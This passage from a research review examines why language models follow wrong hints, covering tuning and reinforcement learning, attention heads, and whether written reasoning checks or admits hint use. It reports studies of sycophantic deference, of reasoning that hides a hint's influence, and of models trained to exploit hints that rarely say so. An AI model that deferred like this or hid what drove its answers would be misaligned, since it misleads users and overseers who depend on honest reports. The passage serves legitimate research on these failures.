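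Gupta and colleagues compare these improvements with the 0.20 to 0.31 by which the tuned models' AUC exceeds chance, and conclude that tuning amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. The comparison is uneven because they subtract the effect of question difficulty only for the base models. Without that subtraction, the AUC for a suggested answer is 0.70 before tuning and 0.83 after. The gap is still large for the other kinds of hint, where the AUC is 0.54 before tuning and 0.73 after.

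### Why chat prompts make base models look resistant

A more serious problem is that the prompts use a chat format, in which base models have never learned to answer questions. A flip requires a right answer without the hint, so a model that can't answer the question will look resistant to hints. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, tested six base models in chat format. Four of them answered only 11% to 16% of the unhinted questions correctly, which left them few opportunities to flip.

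Both base and tuned models can process plain text, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison without chat markers. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped among items that both versions of a model answered correctly without the hint, with the number of such items in brackets.

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
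| Gemma-2-2b | 70 | 62 (93) | 0 | 62 (37) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 71 | 25 (207) | 2 | 37 (51) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 58 (173) | 0 | 48 (40) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 19 (254) | 46 | 14 (207) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25 | 8 (294) | 20 | 15 (88) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 | 43 (142) | 19 | 77 (31) |

In chat format, tuning seems to create hint-following in both Gemma models and Llama, and to greatly increase it in OLMo. In plain text, the base versions of Gemma and Llama already flip on most items, and tuning makes Gemma-2-9b and Llama more resistant. De Marez and colleagues likewise found fewer flips after tuning. Only OLMo flips more after tuning in both formats, and its increase in plain text loses statistical significance when scoring uses the written answers instead of the letter probabilities.

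The format problem also helps explain why Qwen seemed exceptional. The base version of Qwen-2.5-7B can answer questions in chat format, as its 207 usable items show, and it follows hints there. Gupta and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that Qwen's developers had used assistant models to filter some of its pretraining data and write some. This might explain the ability, though they could not test it.

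The weak signal inside the other base models is less informative for the same reason. A model that isn't preparing an answer at the end of a chat prompt is unlikely to represent whether the hint will succeed at that point. It might also flip on different questions than the tuned model does, and labels borrowed from the tuned model would then hide a real signal.

Plain text has its own drawback, since people don't normally use an assistant that way. Gupta and colleagues also report results for Llama's base version in plain text and its tuned version in chat, the usual format for each. The base model flipped on 77% of the items it knew and the tuned model on 63%. But the hint raised the average probability of the hinted option more in the tuned model, by 0.47 compared with 0.31 in the base model. Whether tuning makes Llama more susceptible therefore depends partly on the measure.

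### What two hundred ordinary examples add

If fine-tuning had built hint-following into the attention heads that carry hints, restoring those heads' old weights should weaken it. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Tulu-3-8B, an open assistant fine-tuned from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. In six heads, they restored the base model's values for the weights that determine what each head attends to and what it outputs. Tulu gave the hinted answer on 81% to 82% of prompts after the swap, compared with 80% before.

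Copying weights in the other direction shows that such transplants can have an effect. Putting Tulu's first twelve layers into the base model raised the share of hinted answers in chat format from 21% to 90%. It also raised accuracy without hints from 3% to 72%, so the same layers brought the ability to answer chat questions. The test of the six heads shows only that their own copied weights don't account for the difference between the base and tuned models, because the heads still received their input from Tulu's other layers.

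A small amount of ordinary training has a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base on about 200 general assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the fine-tuned model gave the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of test prompts, compared with 80% for Tulu after fine-tuning on 939,000 examples. Even 200 coding examples produced rates of 81% to 91%.

Meta's own assistant version of Llama had flipped on all of those test prompts, so high rates are unsurprising. But the hint's effect after 200 general examples also matched its effect in the fully fine-tuned model on a set of prompts chosen without looking at any model's answers. The new behaviour uses heads that Meta's assistant also uses. Patching the eight most influential heads from that assistant reversed 54% to 73% of the flips after general training and 37% to 58% after training on coding examples, while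 patching random sets of heads reversed at most 4%.

Two hundred coding examples probably teach a model to treat a chat prompt as a question to answer, and this brings out a tendency to follow hints that it learned in pretraining. They can't teach it that users are usually right about exam questions. Eight turns of ordinary dialogue in the prompt have part of the same effect without any training, which fits the pretraining explanation. Alternatively, because every assistant example shows a reply that does what the user asked, even a few may teach a general habit of going along with the user.

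The OLMo-2-7B results in Gupta and colleagues' earlier paper fit either account. The flip rate among questions the model knew rose from 5.3% in the base version to 57.7% after fine-tuning on conversations. This was the largest change between any two of the model's released versions, but the comparison has the same format problem as the others.

Tuned models don't seem to use a single "follow the hint" signal for every kind of hint. For each kind, Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations on prompts where the model flipped and on prompts where it resisted, then took the difference as a direction. Subtracting this direction reversed 7% to 20% of flips, compared with less than 5% for a random one. Four kinds of hint had nearly the same direction in Qwen, but in Llama and OLMo those four directions were no more alike than the others. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and a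 false earlier reply pointed partly opposite ways. These differences are compatible with shared heads, because the directions may also reflect what makes each kind of hint succeed on some questions and fail on others.

### What reinforcement learning strengthens

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 released versions from successive stages of training, so researchers can track how a hint's effect changes between stages. Gupta and colleagues compared models after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with the same models after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The hint's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

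Most of the increases were modest. With suggestions of varying strength, the effect grew by 0.075 in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and 0.074 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but by only 0.015 in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model and 0.031 in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The largest increase in any test was 0.116, on arithmetic questions.

The effect increased in every comparison except the one for Tulu's 70-billion-parameter model, where it changed by −0.001. This result is little evidence about whether large models are immune, because the released reinforcement learning update changed that model's weights 45 times less than the update at 8 billion parameters did.

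This final stage uses verifiable rewards: the model earns a reward when an automatic check confirms its answer. Agreeing with a wrong hint earns no reward, so a human preference for agreement can't directly explain the increase. The training may have made the models rely more on anything in the prompt that could bear on the answer. If so, right hints and useful context should also have gained influence, but these comparisons include only wrong hints.

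To find out what had changed inside the models, Gupta and colleagues recorded each model's attention patterns on the same prompt before and after reinforcement learning. They then ran each version with the other's patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader head, using its own weights for everything else. For suggested answers, the swap moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, in both directions and in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

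The researchers' first control test for this result failed in Tulu because some random sets of layers moved the effect just as far. Those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. They then drew 20 new sets per model that avoided layer 17 and the other layers already implicated, and each moved less than 30% of the difference. The change is therefore concentrated in particular layers, but in Tulu it isn't confined to the original six. Swapping only the queries, which help determine which tokens each token attends to, moved slightly more than half of the difference in OLMo and about half in Tulu.

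The six layers already affect hint-following before any tuning. When Gupta and colleagues varied those layers' attention to the hint in Llama's base version from zero to four times the normal level, the hint's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning thus seems to strengthen a mechanism that formed during pretraining.

### Created or amplified

The evidence suggests that tuning amplifies models' tendency to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions rather than creating it. Most base models already follow these hints in plain text, and the attention heads involved seem to exist before tuning. In chat format, tuning appears to create the behaviour largely because it teaches models to answer in that format.

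But later training does not always strengthen hint-following. Tulu and Meta's assistant start from the same Llama base, yet the hint's effect is 0.15 to 0.16 lower in Meta's assistant than in Tulu's final version. That difference is about twice the largest increase that reinforcement learning produced in Tulu. Developers can evidently change the strength of hint-following a great deal, whatever tendency the base model starts with.

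The conclusion may not extend to other forms of sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues cite a report by Wei and colleagues that instruction tuning makes models more sycophantic on questions of opinion. Such questions have no right answer to recall, and agreeing with someone's politics may depend on different training data than copying an exam answer does.

### How a reward shifts the odds

A simple calculation shows how training can amplify a tendency to follow hints. Suppose a model gives option j with probability p_j on a hinted prompt before training and q_j after it. Training gives a reward R for the hinted answer and nothing for the others. It also imposes a penalty of weight b on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old distribution, so that the model doesn't change too much. The ideal result maximises

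Σ q_j r_j − b Σ q_j log(q_j/p_j)

where r_j is the reward for option j. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the total, so r_j − b log(q_j/p_j) must have the same value for every option. It follows that q_j is proportional to p_j·exp(r_j/b). The odds of the hinted answer are therefore exp(R/b) times what they were, and its log-odds have risen by R/b. The other answers keep their proportions.

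If R is 1 and b is 0.5, the log-odds rise by 2, the same shift that raised Saturn's probability from 30% to 76% in the planet question. A weaker penalty would produce a larger shift. Neither R nor b depends on whether the answer is right or who suggested it, so this reward would train a model to track only the presence of a hint.

Real rewards are less uniform. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed rewards learned from people's comparisons between replies, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They considered prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. If a model agrees with probability p before training, the change in that probability is

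p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/b) over replies that agree with the user, m₀ is the average over replies that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When training pressure is weak, this happens when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough to make agreement more common.

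The factor p(1−p) means that training changes little if the model almost never agrees with the false belief initially. In this idealised calculation, a reply with zero probability never appears, however large its reward. Real training also changes how a model generalises, so the formula doesn't rule out tuning creating new behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. Under ideal conditions, the learned reward favours agreement on average if the raters do, where their preference in each comparison is measured by the log-odds that they choose the agreeing reply. Raters may favour agreement because they like supportive answers, or because they are trying to reward the truth but share the user's mistake.

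To see how common such gaps are, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and correcting replies had the higher average on the rest. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several replies, which is a simple way to optimise harder for the reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average score and less common on the others.

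Preference training can therefore teach a model to resist some false beliefs and accept others, depending on which ones raters recognise as false. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, but only on prompts that contain a false belief. The model's trainers would need to know which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from accepting correct hints.

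### A reward that ignores the source

The shift of R/b compares two models on the same hinted prompt. Experiments with hints usually compare hinted and unhinted prompts in a single trained model. Guo and colleagues connect the two comparisons by splitting the measured log-odds shift into three parts:

shift after training = A + B − C

A is the hint's effect before training. B is how much training changed the hinted answer's log-odds on the hinted prompt. C, a side effect, is how much training changed that answer's log-odds on the unhinted prompt.

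Suppose the probability of Saturn starts at 30% without a hint and 40% with one, so A is 0.44. Training with R = 1 and b = 0.6 adds 1.67 to the log-odds on the hinted prompt, which raises the probability to 78%. If training also raises it from 30% to 39% on the unhinted prompt, C is 0.40. The hint's measured effect is then 0.44 + 1.67 − 0.40, or 1.71. An experimenter who saw only the final model couldn't tell how much each term contributed to that effect.

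Guo and colleagues lacked the training versions needed to separate these parts in real language models, so they trained a small transformer on 800 synthetic questions with four possible answers each. Hints came from a strong source, which was right about 47.5% of the time, and a weak source, which was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. In the first phase, the model trained on the correct probabilities for each case. In the main version of the experiment, these probabilities required a shift of 1 for the strong source and 0 for the weak one, and the model reproduced them closely.

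In the second phase, the researchers rewarded the model equally for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source had named it. After 5,000 updates, the weak source had a large positive effect even though its hints still carried no information, and the strong source's effect was still larger. The decomposition explains why: the reward increases the effect of both sources' hints by about the same amount, on top of the difference the model had already learned. Real models show a similar pattern with the professor and the dog.

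The second phase contained no unhinted prompts, but the unhinted answers still changed because both kinds of prompt use the same weights. Among answers with final unhinted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the two sources' effects had a correlation of about 0.80. Adding the drift C back reduced it to 0.32, so some questions can look especially susceptible to every source because their baseline has moved. This result depends on which answers are included, since across all of them, adding the drift back raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.92.

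The experiment shows a possible cause of hint-following but doesn't establish the actual cause in Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues deliberately rewarded hint-following, and they chose the version after 5,000 updates because its curves resembled those of real models, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The results from base models also suggest that A may be large before any reward is applied. Testing base models and their later versions with hints attributed to professors and to dogs would show when the dog's hints start to affect the models' answers.

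In the first phase, the training data distinguished reliable sources from useless ones, and even a small transformer learned to give the useless source no weight. It lost that calibration when the reward stopped depending on the source. Larger models that neglect reliability may therefore do so more because of what their training rewarded than because they are unable to learn the distinction.

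## Whether reasoning before answering checks the hint

A model that writes out its reasoning can check a hint before it answers, but it doesn't always do so. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested reasoned before every answer, yet even a hint presented as a dog's opinion influenced them.

How much reasoning helps depends on the question. Gupta and colleagues gave Tulu-3-8B arithmetic problems and knowledge questions with the hint "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. The model answered either immediately or after reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped, counting only items the model answered correctly without the hint, both immediately and after reasoning.

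| Questions | Version of the model | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Before reinforcement learning | 79 | 19 |
| Arithmetic | After reinforcement learning | 90 | 1 |
| Knowledge | Before reinforcement learning | 88 | 63 |
| Knowledge | After reinforcement learning | 96 | 65 |

With both versions pooled, reasoning cut flips from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

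The likely reason is that the model can check a hint only if it can work out the answer independently. A problem such as 17 × 24 contains everything the model needs to reach 408 without the hint. On the planet question, the model can write down how long Jupiter and Saturn take to rotate and compare the two, but it has to recall those figures, and the hint may influence what it recalls. If it writes that Saturn's day lasts nine hours, the comparison will confirm the hint.

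This explanation failed a finer test. Gupta and colleagues also tried questions whose answers they considered partly derivable. They predicted that flip rates after reasoning would fall between the 18% for arithmetic questions and the 68% for knowledge questions in an earlier run, but found rates of 4% and 12%.

The model switches to the hinted answer less often on arithmetic when it reasons first, but this does not prove that it tested the hint. Suppose a hint always adds 4 to the log-odds of the answer it names. If the model gives the hinted number 10% of the time before calculating, the hint raises that to 86%. After the model has written out a correct calculation, the probability of the hinted number may be only 0.1%, and the same hint raises it to 5%. The model then rarely switches, even though it never compared the hint with its own result. Every hint in this comparison was wrong. Including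 correct hints would help distinguish testing from this fixed effect, because a model that tests hints should sometimes notice a conflict and correct its own mistaken calculation.

Making a model more confident by other means doesn't reliably prevent flips. Gupta and colleagues shifted models' activations along a direction that separates questions a model answers confidently from those it doesn't. In 13 settings across four model families, this changed the model's confidence and kept its accuracy high. Higher confidence went with fewer flips in seven settings and more in six. A written calculation may prevent more flips because it stays in the text, where the model can reread it when it answers.

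Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that reasoning reduces sycophancy but also masks it. According to Gupta and colleagues, the paper groups arithmetic and knowledge questions together as objective tasks, so its averages could hide the difference between the two. The flips that remain on knowledge questions fit the idea of masking, because a reader of the reasoning would think the model had reached the wrong answer unaided. Gupta and colleagues searched for words related to the hint in 109 pieces of reasoning that ended in such a flip. The search flagged two, but neither referred to the hint.

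### Noticing, mentioning, relying and testing

Researchers often use a model's reasoning to judge how a hint affected its answer, but "the model used the hint" can mean several things. In the planet question, the model has noticed the hint if its activations encode that the professor named Saturn, which probes can detect during reasoning. It mentions the hint if it writes "the professor says Saturn". It relies on the hint if it would have answered differently without it. It tests the hint only if it compares Saturn with evidence that doesn't come from the professor and would reject Saturn if the two didn't match.

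*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) compared how often eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, noticed hints with how often they mentioned them. The prompts contained either a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified or a statement that a usually correct user believed that answer. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 responses. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

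Mehta's results don't establish that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out, as Mehta concludes, because the original prompt was still in the conversation and a model could find the hint by rereading it. The follow-up question also suggested that there was a hint to find, as Mehta acknowledges. Mehta counts 317 responses in which a model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied it, but the reported confirmation rates leave room for only about 33 denials. The follow-up question also asked whether the hint had influenced the model, so some of the 317 may have denied only the influence.

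An explanation can leave out a hint and still be complete if the hint didn't affect the answer. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag gives the wrong meaning of "GDP", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains the right one without mentioning the tag, which may have had no effect on its answer.

A model can also mention a hint without testing it. In a smaller experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints and state whether they would follow or ignore them. The share of responses that mentioned the hint rose from 51% to 86%, but the share that followed the wrong hint also rose, from 30% to 53%. Mehta didn't match the questions between conditions, so harder questions may explain part of the increase. Still, requiring the models to take a position on the hint did not visibly protect them from following wrong ones.

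The same instruction led models to report hints in 68% of prompts that contained none, according to Mehta. This figure may be much too high, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". A model that wrote "I see no hints" would have counted as reporting one.

### When a mention counts as an acknowledgement

Young used a stricter rule in *Lie to Me*. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning behind each flip depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young also used a looser method that accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes" and referred the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

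The choice of method matters most for hints attributed to a professor. The looser method counted 97.3% of these flips as acknowledged, whereas Claude counted 53.9%. In many cases, then, the model apparently mentioned the professor but gave a different reason for its answer. Since adding the hint changed the answer, the professor's opinion probably mattered more than the reasoning indicated.

Claude may have missed some real acknowledgements. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of a model's reasoning, and Young gave Claude the same judging instructions. If Claude had that limit too, it couldn't have seen a model mention the professor near the end of a long chain of reasoning. The smaller OLMo model's median reasoning was 3,818 tokens long, which is probably several times 4,000 characters.

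How often models are found to mention a hint also depends on which text a researcher reads. Reasoning models write a "thinking" text before the answer that users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 responses that followed a wrong hint. Of these, 55.4% referred to the hint only in the thinking, 32.4% in both texts, and 11.8% in neither. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 answers.

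The divergence Young describes isn't necessarily concealment. A short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room to mention the professor's opinion. Long thinking texts are also more likely to contain keywords such as "source" or "pattern" by chance.

These differences help explain why published acknowledgement rates vary so widely. The best-known rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Yanda Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied opinion heads. According to Young, that paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the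 judge as well as the model.

Yanda Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward. According to Young, these models mentioned exploiting the hints less than 2% of the time. So a model's reasoning is an unreliable sign of whether it used a hint, even when training has made hint use common.

Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that on 445 logic puzzles DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Gemini's reasoning on GSM-Hard, described earlier, showed a similar but weaker pattern. A model that solves the puzzle itself has reason to mention a hint only if the hint contradicts its answer, so these mentions depend on the hint's content. But when a model doesn't mention a correct hint, we can't tell whether it reached the same answer independently or took it from the hint.

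### How a hint acts through the reasoning

A hint can also change the reasoning without appearing in it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning which omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't report everything that influenced an answer. To test whether such reasoning helps produce the answer, they combined prompts and reasoning from different runs. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, they defined two effects:

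direct effect = P(hinted prompt, unhinted reasoning) − P(unhinted prompt, unhinted reasoning)

indirect effect = P(unhinted prompt, hinted reasoning) − P(unhinted prompt, unhinted reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" here means reasoning the model wrote when the prompt contained the hint. The hint has a direct effect if it changes the answer even when the reasoning stays the same. It has an indirect effect if its influence on the reasoning still changes the answer after the hint is removed from the prompt.

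For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models and all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag gave the answer, and the indirect effect when black squares marked it. A tag states the letter outright, so the model can copy it regardless of its reasoning.

These results support Zaman and Srivastava's claim that the reasoning isn't just a story added afterwards, but they give less support to the idea that reasoning tests hints. If the reasoning were an impartial assessment of the options, adding it to a prompt that doesn't mention the professor shouldn't make the professor's choice more likely.

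Qwen-3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length, behaved differently when a metadata tag named an answer. Its indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions, so the reasoning it wrote after seeing the tag made the tagged answer less likely. Qwen may have argued against the tag, but the study doesn't separate right tags from wrong ones, so the model may have done this whether or not the tag was right.

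Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and found that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 flipped responses nearly 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that single responses are incomplete. A model that mentions the hint in only one of eight responses would reach 88% by this measure, since 1 − (7/8)^16 is 0.88, but someone who reads one response would usually miss the hint's influence.

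Errors by the automated judge add to the problem. Compared with human labels, only 36% of the responses it flagged mentioned the hint in the required sense, and it caught only 31% of the responses that did. With 16 attempts per question, even occasional false positives add up quickly.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced the indirect effect sentence by sentence. They tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using MMLU questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

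They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue from there 100 times, and recorded its answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often as sentences were added, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In the planet question, the hint might lead the model to recall a fact about Saturn first, describe it favourably, and then not reconsider. None of these steps needs to contain an obvious error, which would explain why the model continues from the copied text without correcting it. Such models often begin to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. If this means the models reconsidered less, the hint weakened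 a process that could have exposed it.

The experiment covers only reasoning that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, so it can't show how often a model tests a hint and rejects it. It also needs a comparison with reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Copying that reasoning might produce a similar gradual rise, because any argument for an answer makes the answer more likely as it goes on.

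### Sentences that commit the model to a wrong suggestion

Some sentences have a much larger effect than this gradual pattern suggests. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) looked for them in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user discussed a topic over several turns, often with a personal story, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without the conversation.

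To measure a sentence's effect, Duszenko let the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. Duszenko classed the sentence as a sycophantic anchor if accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower after it.

In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested that tectonic plate boundaries cause "tidal waves and sedimentation". The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, which the model at first favoured by about 220 to 1. In its fifth sentence, it referred to the destroyed village and leaned towards the user's answer, moving the odds to about 11 to 1 against the right one. The tsunami was a reason for sympathy but had no bearing on whether the suggestion was correct.

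Duszenko studied 509 responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in detail. Of the 101 that agreed with the user, 87% contained at least one sentence whose effect met the 50-point threshold, and the sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. This differs from the gradual rise that Macar and colleagues found, perhaps because an emotional conversation works differently from a single line about a professor. The threshold also selects abrupt changes.

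"Commit" may be too strong a word for what these sentences do. Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, an average of almost three per response. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points more than twice unless it recovers in between, so the model must often have moved back towards the right answer after a sentence that had supposedly committed it to the wrong one.

The wording of these sentences gives some idea of what the reasoning contained instead of a test of the suggestion. Duszenko had Claude Opus 4.5 sort them into six types. The largest, at 41%, gave plausible but incorrect reasoning for the user's answer. Another 22% presented the suggestion as a constraint to satisfy instead of a hypothesis, and 18% expressed doubt but still ended with the wrong answer.

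If models resisted wrong suggestions by testing them, their correct responses might contain a sentence where the suggestion fails the test and accuracy jumps. Only 13% of the 408 correct responses contained any sentence with an effect of 50 points or more. But many of these responses probably started with a chance of being right that was already too high to rise by 50 points. This method would therefore miss a test that confirmed the answer the model already favoured.

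## Sycophancy, and the cost of ignoring good hints

When a model switches to a user's wrong answer, it may be deferring to the user, or it may respond in much the same way whoever suggests the answer. The rate of switching alone isn't enough to tell which. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a developer who makes the model less responsive to all suggested answers will also make it less responsive to correct suggestions.

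### Deference to a person, or a response to any named answer

Two earlier results suggest that deference to the user is only part of the explanation. An opinion attributed to a dog has a large effect on small models. Mostly the same attention heads carry both a user's opinion and an irrelevant fact that nobody offers as an answer.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested the question directly on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The endorsement came from the user, a third party without credentials, an expert, a reference work, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

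The credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The user had more influence than the third party, although neither offered any support for the answer. That difference comes closest to measuring deference to the user, but it does so imperfectly, because a user who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" may not believe it. The model could therefore have reason to give the report less weight.

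In another test, the user and a second source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. But some of these questions have ten options, and on those, a source that is right 20% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random multiplies the odds of its answer by 2.25. The test therefore doesn't show whether these models would ignore a source that only guesses.

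Deference could also depend on who will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the reply and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Both versions stated that the score depended only on correctness. To check whether the models could use this information, they added a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user received the reply. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both versions.

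This is good evidence that the models don't tailor their factual answers to an audience, but weaker evidence about where the behaviour comes from, because training on human approval could have taught a general habit of agreeing that might persist when no user is present.

The case for separate kinds of sycophancy is stronger outside factual questions. Developers also use the word for excessive praise of a user's work and for siding with the user in a quarrel, where there may be no named answer to copy. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that these behaviours share a mechanism with factual sycophancy. They cite *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, to support the view that the label covers distinct phenomena. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found that the overlap between the representations of factual and opinion sycophancy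 also varies by model, and that the two interfere with each other where they are more distinct.

*PARROT* (2025) describes similar behavioural evidence. Syco-bench tests whether models pick the user's side, mirror the user, judge a text by its supposed author, and accept delusions. Scores on these tests correlate at less than 0.3. This may be because the tests measure different things, but noisy tests of the same thing also correlate weakly.

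When someone names an answer to a factual question, much of what researchers call sycophancy therefore seems to be a response to that answer. The response seems to vary with the source, with an additional effect when the source is the user. This account doesn't cover flattery, and it only partly covers a bare "Are you sure?", which names no answer and works through partly different attention heads.

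### The same flip rate can hide different behaviour

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without hints. Both change 20% of their right answers to wrong ones when given wrong hints, so a test that uses only wrong hints gives them the same score. But when given correct hints on the questions each model got wrong, model A switches to the right answer 80% of the time and model B 20%.

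| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a hint | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right answers lost to wrong hints | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong answers corrected by right hints | 80% | 20% |
| Right when half of the hints are right | 70 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

In the last row, half the hints are right, both on the questions the model knows and on those it doesn't. Each model keeps the 30 right answers that come with right hints and 24 of the 30 that come with wrong ones. Model A corrects 16 of the 20 wrong answers that come with right hints, while model B corrects 4. The hints raise A's accuracy by ten points and lower B's by two.

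Some benchmarks record answer changes in both directions. SycEval calls a change from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on the regressive kind, because a change from wrong to right is not clearly an error. According to *PARROT*, SycEval found overall sycophancy of about 58%, most of it progressive, so counting only regressive changes would cut the rate by more than half.

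Changing to the right answer doesn't prove that a model has good judgement, since a model that gives in to everyone will also accept right answers. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is correct. This agrees with the Bayesian benchmark, where the right weight for a hint depends on its source's reliability.

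Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, designed a test of this distinction. A model first answers a question without help. If the answer is right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. In another version, the user presents the same note as a personal belief. The table gives averages over four sets of questions covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact checking and algebra.

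| Model | Right answers lost under pressure (%) | Wrong answers corrected by the note (%) | Corrected when the user states the note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen gives up far fewer right answers than either Llama model but accepts nearly as many corrections from the note, so a model can be less sycophantic without ignoring good hints. All four models correct fewer answers when the user states the note, whereas special deference to users would make them correct more. The user's version may look less like evidence.

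The difference between the first two columns doesn't measure selectivity in the strict sense. The right answers come with evidence but the wrong suggestions don't, so a model could do well by following anything labelled a reference note. Ma and colleagues did not test false notes. The two columns also cover different questions, which aren't matched on unhinted probability.

A cleaner comparison would keep the hint's wording and source the same and vary only whether the answer it names is right. SycoBench-600, Sinha's benchmark on sycophancy and "correction selectivity", includes neutral questions and user pressure toward both right and wrong answers, according to the benchmark comparison in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Even with this design, the right and wrong answers would need to be ones the model is equally likely to give without a hint.

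### Remedies that weaken right hints too

The simplest way to reduce flips is to make the model attend less to the hint. Gupta and colleagues multiplied attention to the hint by an adjustable factor in every layer, then rescaled the attention weights to sum to one. In Gemma-2-2b, with the hint "I think the answer is X", a factor of 0.1 removed 75% of the extra wrong answers that wrong hints had caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that right hints had added. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same factor removed 85% of the damage and 60% of the benefit, though with only 40 items per condition.

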